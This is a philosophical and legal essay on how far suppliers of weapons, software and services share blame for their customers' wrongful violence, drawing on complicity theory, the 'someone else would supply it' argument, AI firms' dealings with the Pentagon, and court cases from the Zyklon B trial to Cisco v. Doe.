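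The engineer is the most to blame because the engineer knows the most, is one or two decisions away from the strike, and could object the same afternoon. Even so, the engineer is complicit rather than a co-principal. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, the online summary of their framework, consultants who customise and install a biometric database are co-principals if it lets an oppressive regime track innocent people. Those consultants build a system whose purpose is the wrong itself, whereas the engineer adapts software that has a lawful use but that officers use carelessly. If officers were using the software to hunt for families, the engineer would be in the consultants' position.

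The AI developer is further from the strike, but its model's ranking brought the warehouse to the officer's attention. The same summary discusses a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm and contributes to later harm, but is not necessarily to blame for it. A developer that released a general model without knowing of its military use would be in a similar position. But this developer licensed its model for a system that helps rank targets, so it had reason to test how often the model confuses shelters with depots and to ask how officers check the ranking.

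The cloud host's responsibility depends almost entirely on what it knows, because it can no longer plead ignorance once there is a credible report of the practice. After that, its responsibility grows with every month that it could close the account and chooses not to.

The fastener manufacturer knows its bolts are for weapons, but has no particular reason to expect careless strikes. If the base's record became public, the manufacturer would have a reason to reconsider the next order, though it could do nothing about the bolts already in the missiles.

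Closeness in time cannot be what distinguishes the missile maker from the caterer, since the lunch may have come an hour before the strike and the missile years before. The better test is what would have happened without each of them. The officer's carelessness would have killed nobody in that warehouse without missiles, but it would have killed the same fourteen people without lunch. The contractor that feeds the surrounded garrison is different from the caterer, because its food is essential and it knows what the food makes possible. It might still have a good reason to fly the food in, since the soldiers would otherwise starve, but it would have to give that reason.

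### Screws, planks and general software

Makers of ordinary components such as screws often have the strongest claim to being innocent suppliers, because their products seem too mundane to blame anyone for. *Citizens in Camouflage* (Simon, 2023), a doctoral thesis on how civilians help to produce the means of violence, devotes a section of a chapter to the screw. The section opens with a British farmer whom The Guardian interviewed in 2006. He made rabbit hutches, bird houses and gallows on his Suffolk farm, and exported the gallows for £12,000 apiece. Amnesty International publicised the trade when it emerged that he had been trying to sell equipment to Zimbabwe. He said he believed in law and order and that "business is business".

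A farmer who builds a gallows can hardly claim that it is a general product, though his saw and timber were. The merchant who sold him the planks has little to answer for if he sold the same planks to everyone without asking what they were for, because the sale gave no clue about their use. If the farmer sends a drawing marked "trapdoor" and asks for timber cut to fit, the planks are still wood, but the merchant now knows what they are for and has done part of the work of building the gallows.

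A military order can change a component, as the Air Force's order turned Dow's polystyrene into napalm. Suppose the missile manufacturer asks for a bolt of a new alloy and an odd size, to survive the heat of flight, and the fastener manufacturer designs it. Few other firms may be able to make the bolt, which raises the fastener manufacturer's centrality, and nobody outside the missile industry has a use for it. If the fastener manufacturer instead only followed the customer's drawing, its part in the plan would be smaller, but it would still be complicit, as the example of the bomb scientist showed.

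General software can also become specific to military use, as when a firm changes which requests its model refuses for a military customer. An AI developer that trains its model on pictures of rocket depots, or helps the contractor connect it to a target list, gains much better evidence of what the product will do. If another company makes the changes without the developer's help, the developer has not adapted the model, but it is still responsible for what its license allows and for how it responds to what it learns afterwards.

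However, how specific a contribution is doesn't determine how essential it is. A workshop that embroiders squadron badges makes something only the air force wants, but no strike depends on it. The cloud host offers a completely general service, yet the whole targeting system may run on it. An adaptation can also make the wrong less likely. If the engineer adds a warning that appears when the surveillance of a target is more than two days old, that feature exists only because of a military order, but it might have saved the families in the warehouse. Adapting a product brings a supplier closer to its customer's plans, but whether it adds to the supplier's blame depends on what the change does.

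### Factors without agreed weights

The main weakness of the graded account is that nobody has settled how much each factor counts. Lepora and Goodin multiply responsibility, badness and contribution, but they leave open how nearness, centrality and reversibility combine into a single measure of contribution. The abstract of *On complicity and compromise* calls the formula a "decision heuristic". Hugo Slim, reviewing the book, found the framework helpful but "a bit clunky".

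The missing weights can change which supplier is worse. Suppose the cloud host and the fastener manufacturer are equally free and equally well informed, and each gets an invented score from 0 to 1 on three factors. The fastener manufacturer gets 0.3 for how essential it is, 0.1 for nearness and 0.9 for irreversibility, and the cloud host gets 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. With equal weights, the fastener manufacturer is worse, by 1.3 to 1.0. If nearness counts double, the cloud host is worse, by 1.6 to 1.4, and neither weighting is obviously mistaken.

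Philosophers do not agree on the list of factors either. In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan analyse blame within groups through shared intentions, members' influence on one another and what they all know in common. They also distinguish how many of the others' acts a person is to blame for from how much blame the person deserves, which Lepora and Goodin's single score does not.

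The engineer is more responsible than the caterer however the factors are weighted, because the engineer knows more, matters more to the strike, is closer to it in the chain of decisions and has more say in how the software works. People disagree about suppliers in the middle, such as the cloud host and the fastener manufacturer, because each ranks higher than the other on some factors.

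## "If we refuse, someone else will supply it"

A fastener manufacturer that turns down an order for missile bolts can expect a competitor to fill it, so the manufacturer loses the sale and the air force still gets its missiles. Governments reason the same way about arms exports. In 2014, police in Hong Kong used British-made tear gas on unarmed protesters. The Conversation's *Can selling weapons to oppressive and violent states ever be justified* recounts that Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called this "a rather immaterial point" because the police could have bought the gas from the United States.

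A supplier can use this argument without denying that it shares responsibility for what its customer does. The supplier need only claim that refusing would help nobody. Whether that is true depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would supply the same thing if this supplier refused.

### George and the keener rival

Bernard Williams invented the best-known case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him and that, if he refuses, the post will go to a rival with no scruples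 who would probably push the research along faster.

The older man's argument is stronger than the fastener manufacturer's because he thinks refusing would make things worse. Utilitarians judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, and Williams thought they would find it obvious that George should accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly.

Williams thought many people would doubt that the utilitarian answer could be right. He traced it to a doctrine he called negative responsibility, under which people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. In his view, this doctrine leaves out the idea that each of us is "specially responsible for what he does", and with it the value of integrity, which depends on the connection between people's actions and their own projects and convictions.

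In Williams's other example, a traveller finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if the traveller kills one. If he refuses and the soldiers shoot all twenty, the deaths are in some sense the outcome of his refusal, but he has not made the soldiers fire. A captain who told him "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying. Similarly, George's refusal would only leave the post open, and the rival who takes it would be pursuing their own plans.

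Critics may call George squeamish for refusing, since he avoids doing the work himself while others bear the consequences. Williams replied that this charge persuades only people who already think as utilitarians and so treat George's revulsion as one more unpleasant feeling to weigh. To George, the revulsion expresses a belief that the work is wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that he is mistaken.

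Jonathan Glover (1975) argued in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* that people can reject some of their moral feelings without losing their integrity. Someone who recoils from experiments on animals, for example, may decide that the reaction was excessive after considering what the experiments contribute to medicine. Glover named the opposing view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, who urged people in his Nobel lecture to take no part in lies even if lies came to rule the world. He admired people who live by that principle, but he thought admiration for their character misleads us into thinking that they always act rightly.

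The integrity reply is more convincing for George than for the traveller, because nineteen particular people will live if the traveller shoots, whereas George has only a colleague's guess about how hard another chemist would work. The reply also suits a person better than a company. Directors who decline a contract to keep their own consciences clear may put other people's wages at risk, so they need to know whether refusing would do any good.

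### Small shares and thresholds

Glover thought that only consequences matter in the end, so he could not simply dismiss the argument that someone else will do it. He saw how much it would excuse, since someone can always be found to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. He therefore tried to distinguish it from similar-sounding arguments.

One argument is that a single person's share is too small to matter. Sometimes the share only looks small beside the whole problem. Saving one person from a famine hardly changes the famine, but it matters as much as saving one person anywhere else. In other cases the share really is tiny. Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, each with a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead.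 No villager could notice one missing bean, but the village again loses all 10,000. Glover concluded that someone who contributes a hundredth of a noticeable harm has done a hundredth of that harm. By this principle of divisibility, a company that makes bolts for missiles cannot excuse itself on the grounds that its part in each missile is small.

Other harms happen only when a total reaches a threshold. Suppose an air force launches a new offensive each time it receives another 100 crates of missiles, and each offensive wrongfully kills 500 people. A firm that sells one crate, without knowing how many the air force already has, will probably not trigger an offensive. Philosophers such as Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, reply that a small chance of a great harm still counts. If the crate has a 1 in 100 chance of completing a set, the expected number of deaths from selling it is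 five.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky is sceptical of this reply. According to the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), she draws on Mark Budolfson's argument that the details of a supply chain, such as its reserve stocks, may show that a buyer is far from any threshold. If an air force had full warehouses, for example, the real chance might be much less than 1 in 100.

However, none of this answers the argument from replacement. A small contribution matters because it adds to the total, but the total stays the same if someone else would have made that contribution anyway. If one bandit stays at home and another takes his place, the villagers lose the same number of beans. If a competitor sells the crate instead, the air force is just as close to its next offensive.

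Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help much either. Glover followed the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that anyone asking this must describe the act fully. For the chemist, the question becomes what would happen if every qualified scientist took such a job whenever an equally good scientist would otherwise take it, and nothing would change. Ignoring what others will do can also be disastrous. A state that disarmed because universal disarmament would be good might be destroyed.

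The blog post *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) accepts this argument where everyone else is certain to do the harm, and blames "the bad actors". But it treats a moral theory as suspect if its followers could each act rightly by its standards and still cause harm together. That description fits ten firms that each bid for a contract only because the other nine would. None of them was determined to supply the weapon, and the contract went ahead because each firm treated the others' decisions as fixed.

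### What else a refusal changes

Glover's main answer was to count the side effects of taking the job. A scientist who refuses might look for more useful research, which their replacement might never have done. A scientist who accepts makes the work a little more respectable among colleagues, while one who refuses on principle can make it less respectable and campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. Glover also considered a scientist who takes the job in order to work slowly. This would mean deceiving colleagues every day, and Glover doubted that anyone could confine the habit of deceit to one part of life.

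One refusal may also encourage others to refuse. Glover called this kind of effect a spiral and compared it to a run on a currency, in which each loss of confidence leads to the next. He admitted that nobody can predict when a spiral will start or how fast it will move.

Glover admitted that side effects might not outweigh the needs of an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects. Williams thought they were too uncertain to change the utilitarian answer about George, and he noticed that utilitarians demand less evidence for such effects when they support the respectable conclusion. Williams's doubts have less force for a large company. Glover remarked that it could matter a great deal if someone as famous as Bertrand Russell broke ranks, and a company whose refusal makes headlines is in a position closer to Russell's than to George's.

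### Price, quality and persuasion

The political philosopher James Christensen (2015), in *Weapons, Security, and Oppression*, challenges the claim that arms sales make no difference. Competition lowers prices, so an extra seller may allow an oppressive regime to buy more weapons. A seller may also offer better weapons than its rivals. And a government that sells to a regime gives up any chance of persuading other governments not to. Hammond treated American sales of tear gas as a given, but Britain could have tried to change the Americans' minds, as governments often do.

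Christensen notes a weakness in the point about price. Some rival sellers are oppressive states, and cheaper weapons reduce their income. His point about persuasion applies better to governments than to firms, since few manufacturers can negotiate with a foreign ministry. A firm can still influence its competitors by refusing publicly, or by asking its own government to stop everyone from selling.

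In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2022), Christensen argues that sellers to oppressive regimes should presume that a sale will make a difference. Buyers normally choose a supplier for a reason, such as a lower price or a better product. To overturn the presumption, a seller has to know what its competitors are offering, how much of it, at what price and when, and whether their governments might refuse an export licence. An official who approves a sale without looking at the evidence seems to act wrongly even if the sale turns out to change nothing. Britain sometimes issues open licences that set no limit on quantity, and a government that doesn't know how much its firms have sold can't plausibly claim to know that the sales made no difference.

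Some sales may pass this test, and Christensen asks whether those sales would be permissible. He discusses Victor Tadros's variation on the traveller's choice, in which the captain means to kill one villager and offers the traveller jellybeans to do it instead. The villager dies either way, but it is surely wrong to kill for jellybeans. Christensen distinguishes this case from arms sales because the traveller gets the jellybeans only if the villager dies, whereas an arms seller has its money even if rebels destroy the weapons on delivery. He suggests that the seller may still be exploiting people, because it profits from their being at the mercy of a violent government. A funeral director also earns money from death, but does so by making a death easier for the bereaved.

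Christensen also identifies a harm that occurs even if another seller would have made the sale. Only one seller can fill a particular order, but many can offer to fill it, and a regime's victims can reasonably take each offer as an insult, a sign that their lives count for little. The British government invites officials from such regimes to an arms fair in London every two years, and past guests have included Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. Christensen accepts that these insults do not settle whether a sale is wrong, and they seem unlikely to outweigh the deaths a sale would prevent, if it would prevent any. The questions about price, quality and timing matter more. They also apply to firms that supply elected governments, where the presumption that a sale will do harm is weaker.

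### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A firm can sell an air force software for ranking targets. If it sells the software, careless strikes will wrongfully kill 10 people a month for the remaining 24 months of the war, 240 in total. If it refuses, there is a 90% chance that a rival will deliver equally good software four months late. The air force would then use that software for 20 months, so the expected number of wrongful deaths is 0.9 × 10 × 20 = 180. Refusing saves 60 lives on average. Of these, 36 come from the delay and 24 from the 10% chance that nobody takes the firm's place.

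Now suppose that the rival's software more often mistakes shelters for arms depots, so that it causes 30% more wrongful deaths, or 13 a month. The expected number becomes 0.9 × 13 × 20 = 234, and refusing saves only 6 lives. If the rival's software causes 40% more deaths, the number is 252, and refusing costs 12 lives. The general formula is:

lives saved by refusing = (m × T) − p × m × (1 + w) × (T − d)

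Here m is the number of wrongful deaths a month with the firm's product, T is the length of the war in months, p is the chance that a rival steps in, w is how much deadlier the rival's product is, and d is the delay. With these numbers, refusing no longer saves lives if the rival's product is at least a third deadlier.

| What happens if the firm refuses | Expected wrongful deaths | Compared with supplying |
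|---|---|---|
| An equally good rival certainly steps in at once | 240 | No difference |
| An equally good rival is 90% likely, four months late | 180 | 60 fewer |
| As above, but the rival's product is 30% deadlier | 234 | 6 fewer |
| As above, but the rival's product is 40% deadlier | 252 | 12 more |
| An equally good rival is 90% likely, but the war waits for the software and then lasts 24 months | 216 | 24 fewer |

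The last row shows that delaying the software saves lives only if the air force fights without it in the meantime. If the air force postpones its campaign until the software arrives, the same people die later, and refusing helps only if no rival supplies it.

A worse product can be less dangerous. If the rival's software is so slow that the air force carries out fewer strikes, and wrongful deaths fall by 30%, refusing saves 114 lives. So a firm that expects its rival's product to be worse has to ask whether it would be less accurate or only less useful.

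The calculation also leaves out the people the software protects. If the air force is resisting an invasion, more people on its own side may die during four months without good targeting.

A firm that wants the contract has an obvious motive to assume that a careless rival would certainly step in, and quickly. Under McMahan's principle for soldiers, a belief needs better grounds the more lives would be lost if it were wrong, and the same applies to firms. A firm that has never compared its error rate with a competitor's has no grounds for claiming that its own product spares people.

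Even an accurate calculation shows only which choice leads to fewer deaths. The firm contributes nothing to the strikes if it refuses and 252 people die, whereas if it supplies the software and 240 die, it has helped to kill them, though the 12 lives it expected to save may justify the decision. On Lepora and Goodin's account, a firm that supplied the software would be complicit in the lesser of two evils. Kutz would also hold it accountable, because he thinks people can take part in a wrong without making a difference to the outcome. On Williams's view, people who think the work is wrong would not be obliged to do it just because it was expected to save a few lives.

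### Google, Anthropic and their replacements

Project Maven shows how quickly rivals can step in when a company refuses military work. The Pentagon launched the project in 2017 to get technology firms' help in using AI for battlefield intelligence, including finding targets. Google, its main industry partner, withdrew in 2018 after thousands of employees protested. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Palantir quickly took over Google's contract, and that Microsoft, Amazon and the computer vision firm Clarifai also worked on the project after Google left. The project led to the Maven Smart System, which Palantir owns and which the military has used for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran.

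Another firm took over the work after Google withdrew, so anyone at Google who predicted this was right. It is much less clear whether the withdrawal delayed the work or changed its price or quality, because nobody knows what Google would have built or how soon. The withdrawal may also have had the side effects that interested Glover. Toh and Mullins write that the protest forced a public reckoning with the dangers of automating warfare, although they think it did little to make people ask whether the military should buy such systems from private firms at all.

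The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 provides better evidence about delay, because replacing a product already in use took much longer than finding another willing seller. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days, as Anthropic was losing its place, and other AI firms made deals too. But in late October, eight months later, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. Anthropic's models had been the first of their kind on classified military networks. The military was relying more on OpenAI's models but was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

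The armed forces kept using Claude after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company had refused only certain military uses. In the formula, the delay is zero if a customer keeps the old product until the new one is ready. A firm that declines before the customer has built anything around its product may cause a delay, but its competitors then have an easier job because they don't have to disentangle an existing product from the customer's systems.

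Terms matter to a buyer as much as price does, and Toh and Mullins think the later deals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models. If so, the Pentagon found other firms willing to accept conditions that Anthropic had rejected. The contracts alone don't show whether the Pentagon has since used those firms' models for the purposes that Anthropic ruled out. Neither case shows whether replacing the supplier led to more wrongful deaths or fewer, which a firm most needs to know before it claims that its refusal would be pointless or harmful.

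*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* reports interviews in which nobody called ethics an absolute deal-breaker, which suggests that willing replacements are common. But the study, which appeared online in 2025, was Andrew Bowne's doctoral thesis, completed by February 2023, three years before the dispute over Claude. Firms that agree to discuss selling to the Pentagon may also be more open to the idea than firms that do not. Only a handful of companies can build a model that competes with Claude, so a willing firm may not be able to replace it. Bowne also argues that the Pentagon's contract law and purchasing rules are among the biggest obstacles for commercial AI firms, which is a reason to expect delays even when a replacement wants the work.

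The number of willing firms can also shrink, as it did with napalm. Once the other producers had dropped out, Dow could no longer name one that was ready to replace it.

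## How courts have judged suppliers

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied poison gas to the SS. His lawyer argued that if Tesch had refused to cooperate, the SS would certainly have achieved its aims by other means. The court sentenced Tesch to death.

Court decisions are useful evidence on the moral question because judges have to settle real cases after hearing both sides. But judges must also consider whether they have the power to hear a claim, whether the proof justifies a punishment and how a ruling would affect ordinary trade, so a supplier can win on any of these grounds and still be morally to blame. Most of the cases are about when a seller shares responsibility for a customer's wrongdoing. Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon is instead about how a government may treat a supplier that sets conditions.

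### The suppliers of Zyklon B

Zyklon B was almost pure prussic acid, ordinarily used to kill lice and other vermin. Tesch's firm, Tesch & Stabenow, was its only agent east of the Elbe. According to *The Zyklon B Case*, a law report of the trial, the firm took the orders, and another company made the gas and sent it directly to the customers, which included army barracks and concentration camps. The prosecutor charged Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and the firm's senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn, with supplying gas for killing Allied prisoners, "well knowing" its purpose.

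Tesch's lawyer argued that supplying a material with legitimate uses was no war crime, even if Tesch had known something about the killing. Tesch said he had known nothing. But the firm's former bookkeeper, Emil Sehm, testified that he had read one of Tesch's travel reports in 1942. In it, army officers said that burying the Jews they shot was becoming unhygienic and proposed killing them with prussic acid instead. According to Sehm, Tesch had suggested the method he used on vermin and offered to train the SS. A stenographer recalled Tesch telling her, apparently shocked, that the gas was killing people. By early 1944 Auschwitz was receiving nearly two tons of the gas a month.

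No witness gave such testimony against Weinbacher. The prosecution relied on his position. He ran the firm for about 200 days a year while Tesch travelled, and he earned a commission on its profits. In a statement held by the British National Archives, Tesch said that all incoming orders went through Weinbacher's hands. The court convicted both men, and the British hanged them. Inferring what a man knew from his job is a weak basis for an execution, but it is reasonable to expect the person who approves the orders to ask what they are for.

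Drosihn had no say in sales. The Judge Advocate, the lawyer who advised the court, said that if Drosihn could not have influenced or prevented the deliveries to Auschwitz, knowing how the SS used the gas could not make him guilty. The court acquitted Drosihn without giving reasons, so it may have accepted this argument or doubted that he knew.

Influence helps explain why Weinbacher was more responsible than Sehm. Weinbacher's lawyer complained that nobody had charged Sehm, who was also an employee and claimed to have known more. Sehm had made a note of the travel report, then burnt the note on a friend's advice. He may have lacked courage, but unlike Weinbacher, he could not have stopped an order.

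However, influence over sales is too narrow to be a complete moral test, because a person can help in other ways. A memorial exhibition by Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme (2017) reports that Drosihn had taught courses for the SS and the army, although at his trial he denied teaching the SS, and that he returned to the firm as a partner after his acquittal. If he taught SS men to handle the gas knowing what they would do with it, he contributed to murder whether or not he could have stopped a delivery. If he only checked that delousing chambers worked, he may have protected prisoners from disease.

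Three executives of the chemical company IG Farben sat on the board of Degesch, which controlled the sale of Zyklon B. According to the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*, the judges at Nuremberg found no proof that the three had persuasive influence on Degesch's management or significant knowledge of how customers used its products. The board seldom met. The lack of proof was a good reason not to convict them, but a director who rarely asks what a company sells may still be to blame for that, like the officer in the warehouse case who left a report unopened.

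### When selling becomes joining

American courts have dealt with many suppliers who knew about a crime but did not particularly want it to happen. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), the California appeal judge Fleming compared two Supreme Court decisions on the point. In *Falcone* (1940), the justices cleared people who sold large amounts of sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers, because knowing what the buyers were doing did not by itself make the sellers part of their conspiracy. In *Direct Sales* (1943), they upheld the conviction of a drug wholesaler that sold a small-town doctor more than 300 times the morphine he would normally need. The wholesaler had promoted these sales and ignored repeated warnings.

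The two decisions differ partly because of the goods. Anyone could buy sugar, but morphine was a restricted drug, so a huge order was strong evidence that the buyer was breaking the law. The wholesaler also promoted its sales, which suggested that it wanted the trade to continue.

Another reason to acquit the sugar sellers is that conspiracy requires an agreement. As the California Court of Appeal explained in *People v. Samarjian*, conspirators who have promised to help each other pressure one another to go through with the plan, while someone who has only bought tools can abandon it without fearing revenge from the shop. *Falcone* therefore shows that the sellers had not joined the distillers, but not that they were right to keep selling.

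Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service in Los Angeles. He knew that some of his customers were prostitutes, and told the police that he tolerated them as long as they paid their bills. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit prostitution. Fleming held that he plainly had the knowledge, but that the crime also required an intention to further it, and he gave three signs from which a court might infer that intention:

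1. The supplier has a stake in the crime, for example by charging a prostitute an inflated rent for a room.
2. The goods or services have no legitimate use, as with marked cards sold to a casino.
3. The buyer orders far more than any lawful use would require, or illegal customers make up much of the supplier's business.

Lauria showed none of these signs. He charged ordinary prices for an ordinary service, and only nine or ten of his customers were prostitutes. The court upheld the dismissal of the charge. In *People v. Roy*, a companion case in the California Court of Appeal, the operator of another answering service had put two women in touch, and they had agreed to share the profits of prostitution. Fleming treated this as direct evidence of intent, which made the signs unnecessary.

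All three signs have military equivalents. A software contractor that earned a fee for every target struck would have a stake in the number of strikes. A program built to find and kill members of one religion would have no lawful use. A militia of 500 that ordered 20,000 rifles would be buying far more than it could carry. The signs can also miss a guilty supplier. Weinbacher's lawyer argued that killing people takes much less gas than killing insects, so the murders would hardly have shown in the size of the orders.

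Fleming also thought that a court might infer intention from knowledge alone if the crime was serious enough. He cited an English court that had convicted a man for supplying cutting equipment to someone he knew planned to break into a bank. He thought the same would apply to a petrol seller who knew that a customer was making firebombs, and perhaps to an answering service that knowingly helped kidnappers collect a ransom. He reasoned that people have a much stronger duty to keep clear of grave crimes, and that expecting every trader to police petty ones would disrupt daily life. He left open whether knowledge would be enough for every felony.

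This is close to Lepora and Goodin's formula, in which a supplier's blame increases with the badness of the wrong. A supplier that knows an air force is deliberately bombing homes could get little help from Lauria's acquittal, because that crime is among the gravest.

However, all these tests require that the supplier contributed to someone else's crime. The officer's carelessness in the warehouse case may not be a war crime. A firm may also arm an aggressor whose soldiers obey the laws of war. In either case, an ordinary criminal court might be unable to convict the supplier, but the supplier could still share the blame for the deaths.

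### Equipment built to a government's design

Suppliers also face lawsuits over faulty products. David Boyle, a US Marine copilot, drowned when his helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. His family's representative sued the manufacturer, a division of United Technologies, over the design of the escape hatch, which opened outwards, so water pressure could hold it shut. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988) established the government contractor defence.

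A later ruling on the crash of an Osprey military aircraft, published by FindLaw, sets out its three conditions. A contractor escapes liability for a design defect if it can show that:

1. officials signed off on a fairly detailed design,
2. the contractor built what they had approved, and
3. it told them of any danger it knew about and they did not.

Designing military equipment means trading safety against performance and cost. The justices reasoned that officials should make these choices, and that if juries could hold contractors liable for them, contractors would pass the cost on to the government. The warning requirement removes an incentive for contractors to keep quiet about risks.

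The defence has a sound moral basis, since a customer who knowingly accepts a danger takes on much of the responsibility for it. But the defence covers only harm from a defective design. A missile that flies perfectly and kills fourteen people in a shelter has no such defect, so Boyle has no bearing on whether its maker was right to sell it. The justices also did not hold that a contractor who meets the conditions has done nothing wrong. An engineer who warns the air force that a hatch will trap its crews, and then builds it anyway, might regret it even after winning in court.

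AI developers may find the defence hard to use. The justices gave the example of an official who orders standard helicopters by model number, and said the government then has no significant interest in which way the hatch opens. A general AI model that a firm designs and trains by its own methods is like those helicopters, unless the government specified the feature that failed. A developer that hid a failed test, as in one version of the warehouse case, would also not meet the third condition.

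### Guns for cartels and surveillance for China

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, claiming they had helped dealers sell guns illegally to traffickers who armed its drug cartels. Federal law shields gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their guns, but Mexico relied on an exception for makers that take part in unlawful sales. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is not an accomplice to every independent retailer it fails to stop from breaking the law (excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). Mexico had not identified particular criminal sales that the makers assisted.

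The ruling still allows a case against a maker that knowingly helps with an unlawful sale, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit but Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses. A company that kept filling outsized orders from one dealer, knowing that the dealer armed a cartel, would much more closely resemble the morphine wholesaler. Morally, a maker might also deserve blame for refusing to take inexpensive precautions against trafficking, even if the refusal did not make it an accomplice. The ruling is less helpful to firms that sell directly to armed forces, because no independent shop stands between them and the user.

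The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) concerned a supplier accused of a much closer connection. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, alleged that Cisco had designed a surveillance system, the Golden Shield, so that officials could identify and persecute them. The case never reached trial, so the allegations remain unproven. According to Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, the plaintiffs said that Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build the system, that Cisco promised to tailor it to the campaign against Falun Gong, and that the company's internal files described members as "viruses". They said engineers in California then supported and upgraded the system while officials used it to find, arrest and torture thousands of people.

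If the allegations are true, Cisco adapted a product specifically for the wrongdoing, kept improving it and shared at least some of the customer's purpose. Sotomayor quoted the Court's own test for an accomplice, someone who "consciously and culpably" participates in a wrong to help it succeed. On these facts, Cisco would be hard to distinguish from the consultants who customise a biometric database for an oppressive regime, whom Lepora and Goodin's framework treats as co-principals.

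On 23 June 2026 the Court nevertheless ruled for Cisco. The plaintiffs had relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American federal courts over certain violations of international law. By six votes to three, the justices held that courts may not create new rights to sue under it, leaving at most three offences known in the eighteenth century: violating safe conducts, infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy. Eight justices also agreed that a separate law allowing torture victims to sue does not cover people who merely aid torturers.

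Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion rested on the powers of Congress and the risks to foreign policy. Those are reasons for judges to leave such questions to elected politicians, as Luckey wants suppliers to do with military decisions, but the ruling did not find Cisco innocent. Sotomayor noted that Cisco had not disputed that international law recognises liability for aiding and abetting torture. The plaintiffs now argue that the trial court can still hear their claims under state law, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026).

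### Interrogators at Abu Ghraib

The Cisco ruling also undid the verdict against CACI, an American contractor that provided interrogation services at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Three Iraqis whom the US military held there in 2003 and 2004 sued the company in 2008. In November 2024 a jury found CACI liable for conspiracy to commit torture and cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment, and awarded each man $14 million, including $11 million in punitive damages. An appeals court upheld the award 2–1 on 12 March 2026 (Transnational Litigation Blog, *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case*).

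CACI had claimed that it shared the government's immunity from lawsuits. Chambers' *Enemy of All Mankind*, a law firm commentary, explains that the March ruling required a contractor to prove that the government had specifically authorised its conduct, and that working for the army was not enough. This resembles the first condition in Boyle, which requires that the government approve a particular design.

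On 28 August the Fourth Circuit withdrew its opinion and ordered the case dismissed. The judges explained in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026) that the Cisco decision had removed the legal basis for the claims. The plaintiffs had argued that their case resembled piracy because CACI had pursued profit through cruelty, without a government's authority and beyond the reach of any foreign state. Judge Quattlebaum replied in a concurring opinion that piracy means robbery at sea. On 30 November the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026) by the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents them.

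The verdict no longer has legal force, but the judges reversed it for reasons other than the jury's view of the facts. It remains better evidence about CACI's conduct than the untested allegations are about Cisco's. It is weaker evidence about suppliers in general, because interrogators deal with prisoners in person. They are most like the engineer who sits with the targeting officers, and they become co-principals if they join in the abuse.

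CACI had also asked the court to make the US government reimburse it for any damages, but the judges dismissed this request as moot when they reversed the verdict. Reimbursement would not make a company any less to blame for joining in torture.

### What each test requires

The Hamburg court, a British military court, convicted two men who knew about mass murder and could have stopped the supply, without proof that they wanted anyone to die. The California appeal court cleared a man who knew about a petty offence and did not care. The two courts applied different laws, so the comparison is rough, but it supports Fleming's view that courts should need less evidence of purpose when the crime is worse.

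| Case | Knowledge | Purpose | Specificity | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zyklon B (1946) | Required: that the gas would kill prisoners | Not required | An ordinary product was enough | Required, on the Judge Advocate's advice |
| Falcone (1940) | Required, but not enough | Required: joining the buyers' conspiracy | Ordinary goods counted in the sellers' favour | Not at issue |
| Direct Sales (1943) | Required | Required; the jury could infer it from promotion and volume | Restricted drugs counted against the seller | Not at issue |
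| Lauria (1967) | Required; may be enough for grave crimes | Required for minor crimes; three signs can show it | Lack of any lawful use is one sign | Not at issue |
| Boyle (1988), a defence | Supplier must share dangers it knows of | Not at issue | Government must approve reasonably precise specifications | Government must have approved the design |
| Smith & Wesson (2025) | General awareness of bad dealers is not enough | Required: helping the crime succeed | Normally particular unlawful sales | Failing to police independent dealers is not enough |
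| Cisco (2026) | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided |
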